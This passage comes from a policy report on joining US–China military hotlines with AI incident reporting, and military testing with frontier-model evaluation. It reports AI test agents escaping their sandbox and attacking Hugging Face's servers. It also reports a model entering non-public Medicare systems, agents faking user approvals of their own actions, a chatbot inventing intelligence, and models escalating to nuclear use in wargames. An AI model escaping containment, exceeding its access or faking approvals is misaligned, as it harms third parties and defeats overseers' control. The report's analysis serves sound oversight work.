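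By 2026 some proposals dealt with both fears at once. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026), a Reuters report, describes recommendations by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Both take part in a US–China dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson considers an autonomous system that malfunctions, exceeds its instructions or falls under someone else's control, and then attacks the other country's nuclear command network. The attacked government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack. In this scenario, a failure that an IDAIS signatory would recognize could lead to the kind of war that Horowitz and Scharre wanted to prevent. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start such attacks, and Jiang proposes red lines around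 nuclear systems and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Different fears therefore explain the choice of individual measures better than they explain why there are two catalogs. Both catalogs include hotlines, for example, because the same fear motivated them in each case.

### Secrecy

The two catalogs mostly handle secrecy in the same way, even though armed forces protect military secrets and companies protect trade secrets. The owner of a system chooses what to reveal in published test procedures or a system card, and withholds the most sensitive details.

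The catalogs differ more on whether sharing safety knowledge is itself dangerous. Horowitz and Scharre worry that it is, because a safer weapon is usually also more effective.

Shoker and colleagues, by contrast, treat a model's performance and its safety as separate lines of research. In their view, a company can therefore publish its work on safeguards without helping anyone make a model more capable, and they say commercial laboratories often release safety research for this reason. If they are right, companies can take part in joint red-teaming and shared tests more easily than armies can, which may be why these measures appear only in the frontier catalog.

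The distinction works best for refusals. It is weaker for reliability, because a method that stops a model from inventing facts makes it both safer and more useful, including to an intelligence service. Secrecy therefore explains only part of the separation. It accounts for the frontier group's greater willingness to share tests, but both groups wanted to protect capabilities, so that aim gave them no reason to write separate lists.

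### The same people and institutions

The two communities knew each other, although all five explanations can give the opposite impression. Of the 23 people named in the 2023 proceedings, two worked at CNAS, the publisher of the military catalog, and two at CSET. The proceedings quote Horowitz and Scharre's proposal for an autonomous incidents agreement and take definitions of accidents, inadvertent escalation and unintentional conflict from the 2021 article by Horowitz and Kahn. They also cite Toner, who had discussed military CBMs on the CNAS panel, on the meaning of "foundation model".

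Shoker and colleagues also proposed their measures as additions to government commitments such as the *Political Declaration*, not as a rival program. They thought most governments had not fully dealt with the implications of military AI, let alone those of foundation models.

CNAS worked on both subjects at once. *Sharper* (2023), a selection of CNAS experts' work from July of that year, includes a report on how military AI could destabilize relations between the United States and China and an article on keeping AI out of nuclear command. It also includes advice to the White House on frontier models and a paper on how to regulate them. One of the experts, Bill Drexel, was a named participant in the OpenAI workshop and co-wrote an article on the dangers of Chinese AI that raises autonomous weapons and war at machine speed.

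The selection suggests that the catalogs also split because the same institution wrote for different readers, a reason that none of the five explanations quite captures. The nuclear article calls for an agreement between states, while the work on frontier models mostly recommends domestic rules for developers. Sponsors probably mattered as well. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, paid for the 2021 report, which starts from competition between armed forces. OpenAI's Geopolitics Team co-hosted the 2023 workshop, which started from the kind of product OpenAI sells. No document shows that either sponsor asked for a narrow list, but each project's starting question would have been enough to produce one.

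Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania that Horowitz directed in 2021, now treats the two subjects as connected. Its *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says that concerns about military AI and civilian AI safety have both built momentum for cooperation, which has already made modest progress on nuclear risks. The center has started a project to look for further measures and suspects that agreements on AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than those on other AI or nuclear questions.

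### Government departments

Governments might also have kept the catalogs apart by assigning military and frontier AI to different offices. China and the United States organize this work differently, so comparing them offers a rough test. In China, AI is a formal responsibility of the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control, which also handles nuclear weapons, missiles and non-proliferation. Baptista and Chen found no equivalent in Washington, where the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share the work.

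The division of offices does not seem decisive, because in China one department apparently follows both military AI and frontier models, yet the government has not clearly produced a joint list. Lonergan cites an official Chinese position paper from 2021 that deals specifically with military AI and warns of miscalculation and escalation. The Shanghai action plan of 2025 is a separate document. The comparison is imperfect, since China has moved AI into its arms control bureaucracy gradually and the position paper may reflect an earlier arrangement.

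The American arrangement has more visibly affected who negotiates. The State Department produced the *Political Declaration*, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York in September 2026. According to Lonergan, American officials at the meeting proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI-related incidents that affect national security. Bessent compared the need for transparency to the need for it in any cross-border activity.

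The phrase "AI-related national security incidents" could cover both a stray drone and a model that attacks a power grid. The two governments' accounts of the presidents' meeting later that month do not narrow its meaning. The American account announces a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for "SI incidents", which sounds like the frontier catalogs. The Chinese account refers to preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control, wording that Lonergan connects to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Officials who worry about both kinds of AI have therefore agreed on a channel but have not yet decided which kind it is for.

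### Armed forces as customers

Most of these explanations assume that military systems and commercial models are different things, but this is no longer true for the largest military buyer. The assumption was already doubtful in 2023, when Shoker and colleagues cited two products for defense customers, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform and Scale AI's Donovan, as signs that security organizations were adopting foundation models.

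In June and July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four frontier-model developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, an internal service that offered a government version of Google's Gemini to about three million military, civilian and contract personnel. Much of this use is office work. In 2021 Toner had called commercial products sensible for personnel systems and other back-office functions, but she wanted far more caution for anything that might involve killing people.

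In February 2026 a dispute over that line led to a public break between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions in its terms, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run such weapons. Pentagon officials replied that the law already set the limits and that a supplier should not add its own. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified use the same day. Anthropic went to court in March.

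The dispute changes the ownership explanation most. Anthropic tried to impose by contract the kind of weapons limit that the military catalog expects states to agree on among themselves. The government could turn to another supplier within a day, so a rival state had little reason to feel reassured by Anthropic's terms. But a government that depends on commercial models has less control over them than over a missile built to its own specification. It may need a developer's help to explain what a model did, and possibly to keep a promise about what a model will do. Ownership is still a good reason to give companies and governments different duties, but it is now a weaker reason to list those duties separately.

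Timing no longer explains why the catalogs are separate, since everyone who writes one today knows about frontier models. The events they aim to prevent also overlap more, now that a commercial model's error in an intelligence summary could contribute to an unintended war. Proliferation and misuse by private groups remain a separate problem, because rules for encounters between navies do not cover a terrorist's use of a chatbot.

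Separate mandates and secrecy remain the strongest obstacles. The General Assembly still handles civilian and military AI under separate texts, and the EU's rules stop applying when an army uses a civilian model. Secrecy may have become a greater obstacle, because the developer of a model on a classified network still wants to protect its trade secrets and the armed forces now want to hide how they use the model. They may also have adapted it, in which case the published system card describes a different version from the one a rival needs to understand.

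## How to join military hotlines and AI incident reporting

Both catalogs include a hotline that one government can use to ask another about an alarming event, so it is the first candidate for a merger. At the September 2026 summit, the United States and China agreed on their AI incident channel and also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Neither government has published how the two arrangements will work, so the two countries could still join them.

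### The September 2026 agreement

According to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed the channel to Vice Premier He in New York on September 20 but did not explain to reporters how it would work. Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed an official AI dialogue in May without formalizing it. The New York talks left out American export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). This omission probably made agreement easier.

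At first Chinese officials confirmed less than Bessent had announced. On September 24 a Commerce Ministry spokesman said that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during their eighth round of trade consultations, but he did not mention a channel (Qin, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?") (Huxiu, 2026), a commentary by the Chinese blogger Wang Zhiyuan, reports that China's Foreign Ministry referred a question about the hotline to other departments and that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the hotline a concept.

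Both governments confirmed the channel after the presidents met in Washington. The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese terms appear in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI dialogue |
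| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI-related incidents" |

The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text keeps "AI". The difference may not affect what the channel covers, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). It would matter if American officials later applied the term only to the most advanced models. The channel would then not cover a drone with ordinary navigation software.

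According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides had separately agreed to sign a memorandum on strengthening crisis communications and preventing crises between their militaries. The one-page Chinese statement gave few details. The summit produced a dialogue linked to trade talks, an incident channel without a named operator, and a promise of better military communications, with no stated connection between the last two.

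### What happened in November

On November 10 Bessent said the dialogue would share methods for testing advanced models and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had not announced a date for the next exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also had not said who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

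Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

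Press accounts of the summit do not mention a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether one took place. The US government may regard the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. On November 23, the Brookings Institution held an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), about how the two countries were moving forward.

The most specific public result is a principle that Bessent described to CNBC. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At one point in the interview he said the pledge covers "any military decisions" made by AI, which could include a drone's evasive turn, and at another he limited it to "major" military actions. Both versions go beyond the 2024 statement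 by Biden and Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and the pledge does not settle any detail of the incident channel.

### The Chinese cargo ship

Two days before the New York meeting, CNN reported a near miss that involved humans at every stage. Huxiu gives this account of CNN's story. In the spring of 2026, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot for a routine analysis of a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrote that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the report and concluded it was baseless, and the military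 called off the operation.

CNN had four sources for the story. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said they did not know about the matter. Neither government has publicly confirmed it.

Wang suggests that the incident led to the channel, because the report, the New York talks and the agreement followed one another within nine days. The dates are weak evidence for this, since the presidents had already discussed an AI dialogue in May and neither government has connected the ship to the agreement.

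No one could have sent an AI alert during the operation, because the Americans did not yet know that the chatbot was wrong. They believed they had ordinary intelligence about a ship. If they had wanted to ask Beijing about the cargo, they would naturally have used a diplomatic or military line, such as the telephone link that the two defense ministries have had since 2008. But they would have had a strong reason not to ask, since a warning could have given the crew time to hide or destroy the cargo.

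An incident line becomes useful once American troops start boarding a Chinese ship, because Chinese officials would otherwise have to guess why. A military officer could tell them that the troops were looking for nuclear components, and that the intelligence came partly from an AI system and was under review. The information about the AI system is the kind that belongs in a report on model failures, but it has to go over the military line because Chinese officials will be asking their questions there.

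### Agents that left their test environments

Incidents at AI companies present the opposite problem. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. According to Huxiu, the agents set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages over about a week. About 700 of the agents broke out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained private data. OpenAI later published a 37-page report on the incident.

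A month earlier, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had viewed records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic has also disclosed that agents left test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December 2026.

The US–China channel would have had no part in either OpenAI case. OpenAI could contact Hugging Face directly because it is a company with offices in the United States. Australia is an American ally whose cyber security officials already work with their American counterparts.

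But the agents could have reached a network in China. Chinese defenders would have seen hundreds of coordinated attackers coming from American servers and might well have suspected an American intelligence agency. In 2015 the two governments agreed on a hotline for cybercrime, but they designed it to resolve problems with requests for investigative help, which is slow work. A defense official on the military line could deny that the armed forces were responsible, but would probably know nothing about an experiment at OpenAI.

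| | Cargo ship | Agents, if they had reached a Chinese network |
|---|---|---|
| Who could know first that AI was at fault | A military analyst | The developer |
| What the other government would see | Troops boarding a ship | A coordinated cyber attack |
| Closest existing line | Military | Cybercrime hotline or cyber security agencies |
| What that line would lack | Any reason to mention AI | Knowledge held by the company |

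### What counts as an incident

American press reports describe a high threshold, under which an AI event must be able to seriously threaten national security. According to Huxiu, their examples include AI systems that go out of control and cause damage, events involving nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, technology leaks and attacks on critical facilities. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) also lists out-of-control agents as a main concern. Neither government's official text contains a definition.

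Wang writes that Chinese officials stress reciprocity and would not accept a rule that let Washington alone decide what Beijing must report. Christopher LaRoche argues, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarized by EconoTimes, that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when to give notice. Without them, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A definition based on effects would avoid most of the argument over "AI" and "super intelligence". Governments could treat an event as reportable if it meets three conditions:

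- an AI system did something that no authorized person intended, or gave false information that led to military action or nearly did;
- the event has affected the other country's territory, forces, ships or networks, or may soon do so;
- the other government could reasonably mistake it for a deliberate act.

A drone that strays across a border because of a software fault qualifies. The boarding of the cargo ship also qualifies, and an attack by escaped agents on a Chinese network would too. The attack on Hugging Face does not qualify, because it had no effect on China. A test result showing that a model can design a biochemical agent does not qualify either, and belongs in ordinary incident sharing.

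The main argument for joining military hotlines and AI incident reporting is that the same three conditions work for both a weapon and a chatbot. Each country would also apply the conditions to its own systems, so neither would be writing rules for the other.

### How many alerts would be real

Even with a good definition, officials must still judge uncertain events quickly. As a hypothetical example, suppose a government reviews 1,000 AI events a year, of which 10 are dangerous. Its screening process catches 90% of the dangerous events and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

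The screen catches 9 of the 10 dangerous events. It also flags 5% of the other 990, which is 49.5, or about 50. The share of alerts that are real is therefore:

9 ÷ (9 + 49.5) = about 15%

Although the screen is right about 95% of the time, more than five out of six alerts would be false because harmless events outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1. The number of events is plausible. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain had recorded 1,664 cases of AI slipping out of human control by August 9, 2026, according to Huxiu, and most did no real damage. In some, agents faked a user's message to approve their own actions.

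Changing the screen changes the balance between false alerts and missed dangers, as these further invented cases show.

| Screen | Real alerts | False alerts | Dangers missed | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 9 | about 50 | 1 | 15% |
| Looser: catches 100%, wrongly flags 20% | 10 | 198 | 0 | 5% |
| Stricter: catches 70%, wrongly flags 1% | 7 | about 10 | 3 | 41% |
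| Original, plus a reviewer who confirms 90% of real alerts and 10% of false ones | about 8 | about 5 | about 2 | 62% |

The second reviewer helps most, much as the senior analyst did in the cargo ship case. A reviewer who trusts the machine as much as the first analyst did would add little, because the benefit depends on judging the evidence independently. Review also takes time, which may be short if armed forces are already reacting.

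Governments should also require less certainty before warning about their own systems than before accusing the other side. A government that wrongly warns, "One of our systems may be in your network," loses some face but is unlikely to start a fight. A false message that the other side's AI is attacking could do real harm.

### Who sends the alert and who answers

Bessent has said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. Each side also needs a right to ask the other about an incident, because the victim of a cyber attack may notice it before the country where the attack started does. The European rule for hazardous military incidents already provides for both notifying and asking.

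Deciding who answers is harder, because the agreement grew out of trade talks. The Treasury has led for the United States, and China's Commerce Ministry announced the first dialogue. These officials meet regularly, which helped them reach an agreement. But economic officials do not normally handle military emergencies at night, and either government might suspend the contact in a tariff dispute. Tianjiao Jiang's proposal for a military hotline on AI incidents, from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, would solve the first problem, but military officers would know little about a failure inside a company.

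Each government could keep separate military and civilian lines and join them through a duty desk that can pass messages between the two. Governments would first report an event involving forces, ships or aircraft on the military line, and an event on a computer network on the civilian line unless it affected military systems. Both lines would use the same definition and message form, so a government would not lose time arguing about which line the other side should have used.

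Under this arrangement, officers might hold back a message while they decide which desk should handle it, so the rules should require them to send it first and transfer it later. A shared desk could also give military intelligence officers access to what companies report in confidence. Governments could limit that access by passing on only the facts in the message and leaving the company's technical records with the civilian office.

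According to Lim and Kok, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University recommends designated contact points, agreed classes of incident, and emergency procedures. Sun thinks these would help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. The militaries' memorandum and the AI channel both need all three, so officials could draft them together even if the two governments sign them separately.

### How a company's knowledge reaches the line

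Lim and Kok identify private-sector involvement as missing from the American proposal. The channel would have depended on it in the case of the escaped agents, because the government could not have told anyone that the attack came from an experiment until OpenAI recognized what was happening and told an official.

A company should report to its own government and not directly to a foreign one. A direct call from an American developer to Beijing could expose trade secrets or break export rules. Chinese officials would also have no way of knowing whether the company spoke for Washington. The route would therefore have four steps:

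1. The developer notices that a system has left its test environment and tells a government office that someone staffs day and night.
2. The office checks whether the event has affected another country, with one of the developer's engineers on call.
3. An official with authority to do so approves a short message without technical secrets.
4. The duty desk sends the message, while the company tries to stop the system and preserves its records.

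The developer needs to know in advance what it must report and whether the report could lead to punishment. If every notice can bring a fine or a lawsuit, company lawyers will want to investigate before anyone calls. Governments could promise not to use the initial warning as evidence against the company, while leaving regulators free to investigate the incident. That protection would have to come from domestic law, since a US–China agreement cannot provide it on its own.

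China would need an equivalent route for its developers to report incidents. Otherwise the channel would mostly carry reports of American failures, which neither side would accept for long. No reporting rule can fully cover openly available models, because the company that released a model may not know who is running it.

Brookings researcher Kyle Chan suggests that cooperation could start with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. Incident messages suit this approach because the other government needs to know which addresses an attack is coming from and how to block them, not how the developer trained the model.

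### What the message says and what the receiver does

A fixed form would save time and make it harder to leave out an awkward fact. The table shows the form filled in for invented versions of the two cases, one in which the boarding had begun and one in which the agents had reached a Chinese network.

| Part of the message | Cargo ship | Escaped agents |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening | US troops are boarding a named ship | Test agents are attacking a named network |
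| The role of AI | AI-generated intelligence contributed to the decision | The agents acted outside their instructions |
| Who gave the order | A US commander ordered the boarding | Nobody ordered the attack |
| Whether it continues | The search has stopped while analysts check the intelligence | The developer has stopped some agents but not all |
| What the receiver can check | The ship's cargo records | The addresses and times of the attacks |
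| What the sender asks for | A copy of the cargo records | Blocking of the addresses and preservation of records |
| Next message | In 30 minutes | In 60 minutes |

Text is better than voice, as with the 1963 hotline. The table row on what the receiver can check matters most between rivals. Chinese officials could not verify that nobody in Washington ordered a cyber attack, but they could see whether the attacks came from the listed addresses and stopped when the Americans said they would. If several such details proved correct, the rest of the message would be more believable.

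The receiver should first confirm that the message arrived, even if it has nothing to add. It should then pass the message to the commanders or network defenders dealing with the event, since an explanation can't help them if it stays in a foreign ministry. Next, it should compare the checkable details with its own records and send back what it finds. The two sides could later review each case in private, as the American and Soviet navies did at their annual meetings.

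A government that receives an alert should remain free to defend itself. Otherwise, an attacker could launch a deliberate operation and use the hotline to call it an accident. The receiver can block the attacking addresses or keep its ships at a distance while it checks the claim, but it should delay retaliation if it safely can. If a government repeatedly blamed accidents for attacks that served its interests, others would soon stop believing its messages.

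### Whether China would answer

The main objection is that China might not answer a call. Its military refused one from Lloyd Austin in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China's Defense Ministry said that the American use of force had not created a proper atmosphere for talks. Lim and Kok recall that US officials also could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The Americans needed to explain a mistake, which is the purpose of the new channel.

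The 2023 workshop offered two explanations for China's refusal of Austin's call. If Chinese officers see CBMs as a disadvantage, perhaps because a reliable hotline would make it safer for American forces to operate near China, better procedures would not change their view. If officers mainly fear blame for a mistake, procedures could help a great deal, because a duty officer could acknowledge a written message under standing orders without speaking for the government.

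Lonergan gives a reason to expect more interest in an AI channel. Both countries compete fiercely over AI but worry about its risks, especially in decisions about nuclear weapons. China's leaders also see AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's security. An AI channel could therefore protect China from American accidents as much as it protects the United States from Chinese ones, whereas Chinese officers may have thought that a hotline for encounters near their coast mostly benefited the United States. However, concern for the Party's security could make officials reluctant to admit that a Chinese system had gone out of control.

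*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organization, calls for the United States and China to develop a habit of talking before an emergency. This addresses the fear of blame more than the strategic objection, because an officer who exchanges routine messages every week takes less of a risk by answering an urgent one.

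Neither reply shows that China would respond in a serious crisis. Lim and Kok report that Manoj Harjani, a researcher at RSIS in Singapore, considers the mechanism well within reach but asks whether the two sides will use it effectively. A request for a conversation fails if the other side refuses, but a written warning that lists the attacking addresses can help the people who read it even if they never reply. The governments could begin with such one-way notices and regular test messages. If Beijing or Washington stopped acknowledging the tests whenever relations worsened, the other side would know before an emergency that it could not rely on the line for answers.

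## How to join military testing and frontier-model evaluation

Both catalogs call for testing, which should find failures before a hotline is needed, so it is the second candidate for a merger. Military testers check one system in its intended setting, while evaluators of frontier models test a general model across many settings. A commercial model that helps officers make decisions needs both kinds of test.

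### Why one kind of test is not enough

Military testers could have measured how often the chatbot that reportedly made up nuclear components on a Chinese cargo ship makes such errors in the job it was used for. They could have given it several hundred old ship reports whose contents they already knew, with the instructions and documents that analysts normally use, and counted the false cargoes. But testers mostly try the conditions they expect. Someone who buys a tool for summarizing ship reports may not think to check whether its advice becomes more aggressive when a user mentions a deadline. Evaluators who do not know how customers will use a model try a wider range of situations, so they are more likely to find such a tendency.

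General evaluations have the opposite gap, because a model's performance depends heavily on the job. *WARBENCH* (2026) reports that real-world deployment constraints severely weakened the tactical choices of nine leading models in tests of military decision-making. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) examines how models reasoned about the 2026 conflict in the Middle East using only the information available at each moment. The models were generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous ones with many actors. An officer who has seen a model forecast fuel shortages well could trust it too much when it judges an enemy's intentions.

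*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model given its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the base model and needs a separate evaluation.

The two kinds of test can therefore work in sequence. Evaluators find a tendency in the general model, military testers check whether it persists in the complete system, and the evaluators use any failures found there as new test cases. A ministry and a developer in the same country could arrange this by contract, but rival states would first have to decide what each can safely show the other.

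### Whether better tests give a rival better weapons

A rival that learns to test well may field better weapons, so Horowitz and Scharre want each state to judge whether it is in more danger from a rival's reliable weapons than from unreliable ones. They suggest that states describe how their bureaucracies organize testing but withhold the technical details.

Shoker and colleagues expect less conflict because they think laboratories can share their work on safeguards while keeping their work on performance private.

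Recent training methods make safety and performance harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Developers call the task and its scoring program an environment. An automated test has the same two parts, so the same software can often be used to test a model or to train it.

Developers already use environments for both training and evaluation. The research group Epoch AI quotes an employee of a startup that builds environments, who estimated that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to 1. *Reasoning Gym* (2025) presents a program that generates practically unlimited reasoning problems, which its developers used to train and evaluate models. *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report*, by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, describes a model they released with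 a wide collection of environments for both purposes.

Scores also guide developers who never train on the test itself. In the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert puts evaluation at the core of AI progress and explains that every training decision in the course, from the mix of data to the version that ships, depends on benchmark numbers. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on the model, lists cybersecurity beside coding among the agent capabilities that its developers measure. A safety evaluator may treat a high cybersecurity score as a warning, even though the developers want one.

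This evidence supports Horowitz and Scharre's account of how the harm could happen, but gives little indication of how large it would be, because none of these sources measures what a rival's armed forces would gain from a shared test. Much of the software is already public, so another copy would add little.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, also considers it unlikely that cooperation on evaluations would directly advance the most capable models, because evaluators mainly measure systems and do not improve them. But the paper identifies two ways in which a rival could benefit:

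- Evaluators use special techniques to draw out a model's best performance, and developers can build these into their products. Telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and some reasoning models now carry that instruction permanently.
- A numerical score for a dangerous ability helps anyone who is trying to develop that ability, because it shows whether they are making progress.

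The label "safety" or "performance" is therefore a poor guide to whether a state should share a test. A better guide is what a model would learn if someone trained it to score well. Training on a test of breaking into networks would teach it to hack, while training on a test of refusals would teach it to refuse, although someone could reverse the scoring to reward harmful answers.

A test of whether a model gives the same advice each time is harder to judge. It could make a rival's military planning more effective, but it could also reduce the chance that one stray recommendation worsens a crisis. States cannot avoid the choice that Horowitz and Scharre describe, though they may sometimes prefer that a rival's model be more reliable.

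The United States made such a choice in the early 1960s, when it shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, which prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. Both countries gained from preventing an accident, and Bucknall and colleagues note that early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. Unlike these devices, which do not make a warhead more powerful, changes that make an AI adviser more consistent usually also make it better.

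### What a state could disclose

The table orders six possible disclosures by how much they reveal about the sender's own systems, from least to most.

| Disclosure | What a rival would learn | What would remain in doubt | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of approving officials | Who answers for a system | Whether anyone tests it | Security of the officials |
| Procedures | Which approvals and minimum standards apply | Whether staff follow them | Secrecy, if a standard hints at a capability |
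| Test methods | What the sender counts as a failure | How its systems score | Export law; use of the tests for training |
| Results | How one version performed | Whether the sender reported everything | Military secrecy |
| Joint red-teaming | Failures that its own experts saw | How the system behaves outside the session | Export law; access to computers and test equipment |
| Access to the model | The results of tests it chose itself | Whether the armed forces use this version | Export law; trade secrets; theft |

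A government can start at the top at little risk. A rival would learn that the government has thought about the danger, but not that its engineers have dealt with it.

Export law becomes a problem once the parties exchange technical content. The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover technologies on the US Munitions List, including some with civilian uses. Shoker and colleagues report that these rules lead many laboratories to red-team only with uncontrolled information. This leaves a gap in any joint test, because some of the questions that best show whether a model can help build a weapon are ones an American company may not legally discuss with a Chinese one.

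Researchers may also have to consult the Commerce Control List, a separate American list covering items such as encryption software, and check foreign colleagues against sanctions lists. Bucknall and colleagues find that few of these rules address AI's particular features, so someone planning a joint test gets little guidance on which parts are risky. The two sides could avoid these legal restrictions by running the sensitive tests separately and working together only on public material. Early experiments suggest that a secure environment can let evaluators test a model while keeping the test questions private.

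Secrecy limits the sharing of results for a different reason. A state that revealed that its decision aid becomes aggressive near a deadline would tell an enemy how to manipulate it. Test methods reveal less about the state that shares them but may do more to help a rival improve its own systems. A government that mainly fears Horowitz and Scharre's problem might therefore prefer to share a short summary of results before sharing a test that a computer can score.

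Joint red-teaming can require privileged access to the model and to the computers that run the tests, and a dishonest partner could tamper with either. Rivals could reduce this risk by practicing on an openly available model that belongs to neither government. Each side would learn how the other's experts work and what they consider a failure, but nothing directly about the other's own systems.

### Wargames as a common test

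Simulated crises suit both military planners, who already use wargames, and AI developers, who can run the simulations thousands of times to look for tendencies in a model. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model can still influence the assessments and options those humans see.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Its options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

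Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. None of the three ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, so someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have called it restrained.

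Payne also built accidents into the game. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model. Two such accidents turned GPT-5.2's already extreme moves into all-out nuclear war. The opponent could see the attack but couldn't tell it was an accident, which is the kind of confusion an incident channel is meant to clear up.

The study is limited by its small sample of 21 games and its artificial states and victory conditions. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the story.

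Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, published a much larger test in August 2026. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team varied which country the model advised and how the question described the threat. Eight American and Chinese models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, for 380,560 responses. The team shuffled the answer options each time because models can favor certain positions in a list.

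On the escalation questions, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended a nuclear threat in 8% to 22% of responses, depending on the model. A model's five runs all agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. More consistent models were not necessarily more restrained, since Gemini was the most consistent on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

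The country the models advised affected their choices more than the wording did. On average, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

Their test is also limited because models picked from a short list in a single step, all the questions were in English, and no human experts answered the same questions for comparison. When the researchers added "none of the above" as an option to a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it 19% of the time.

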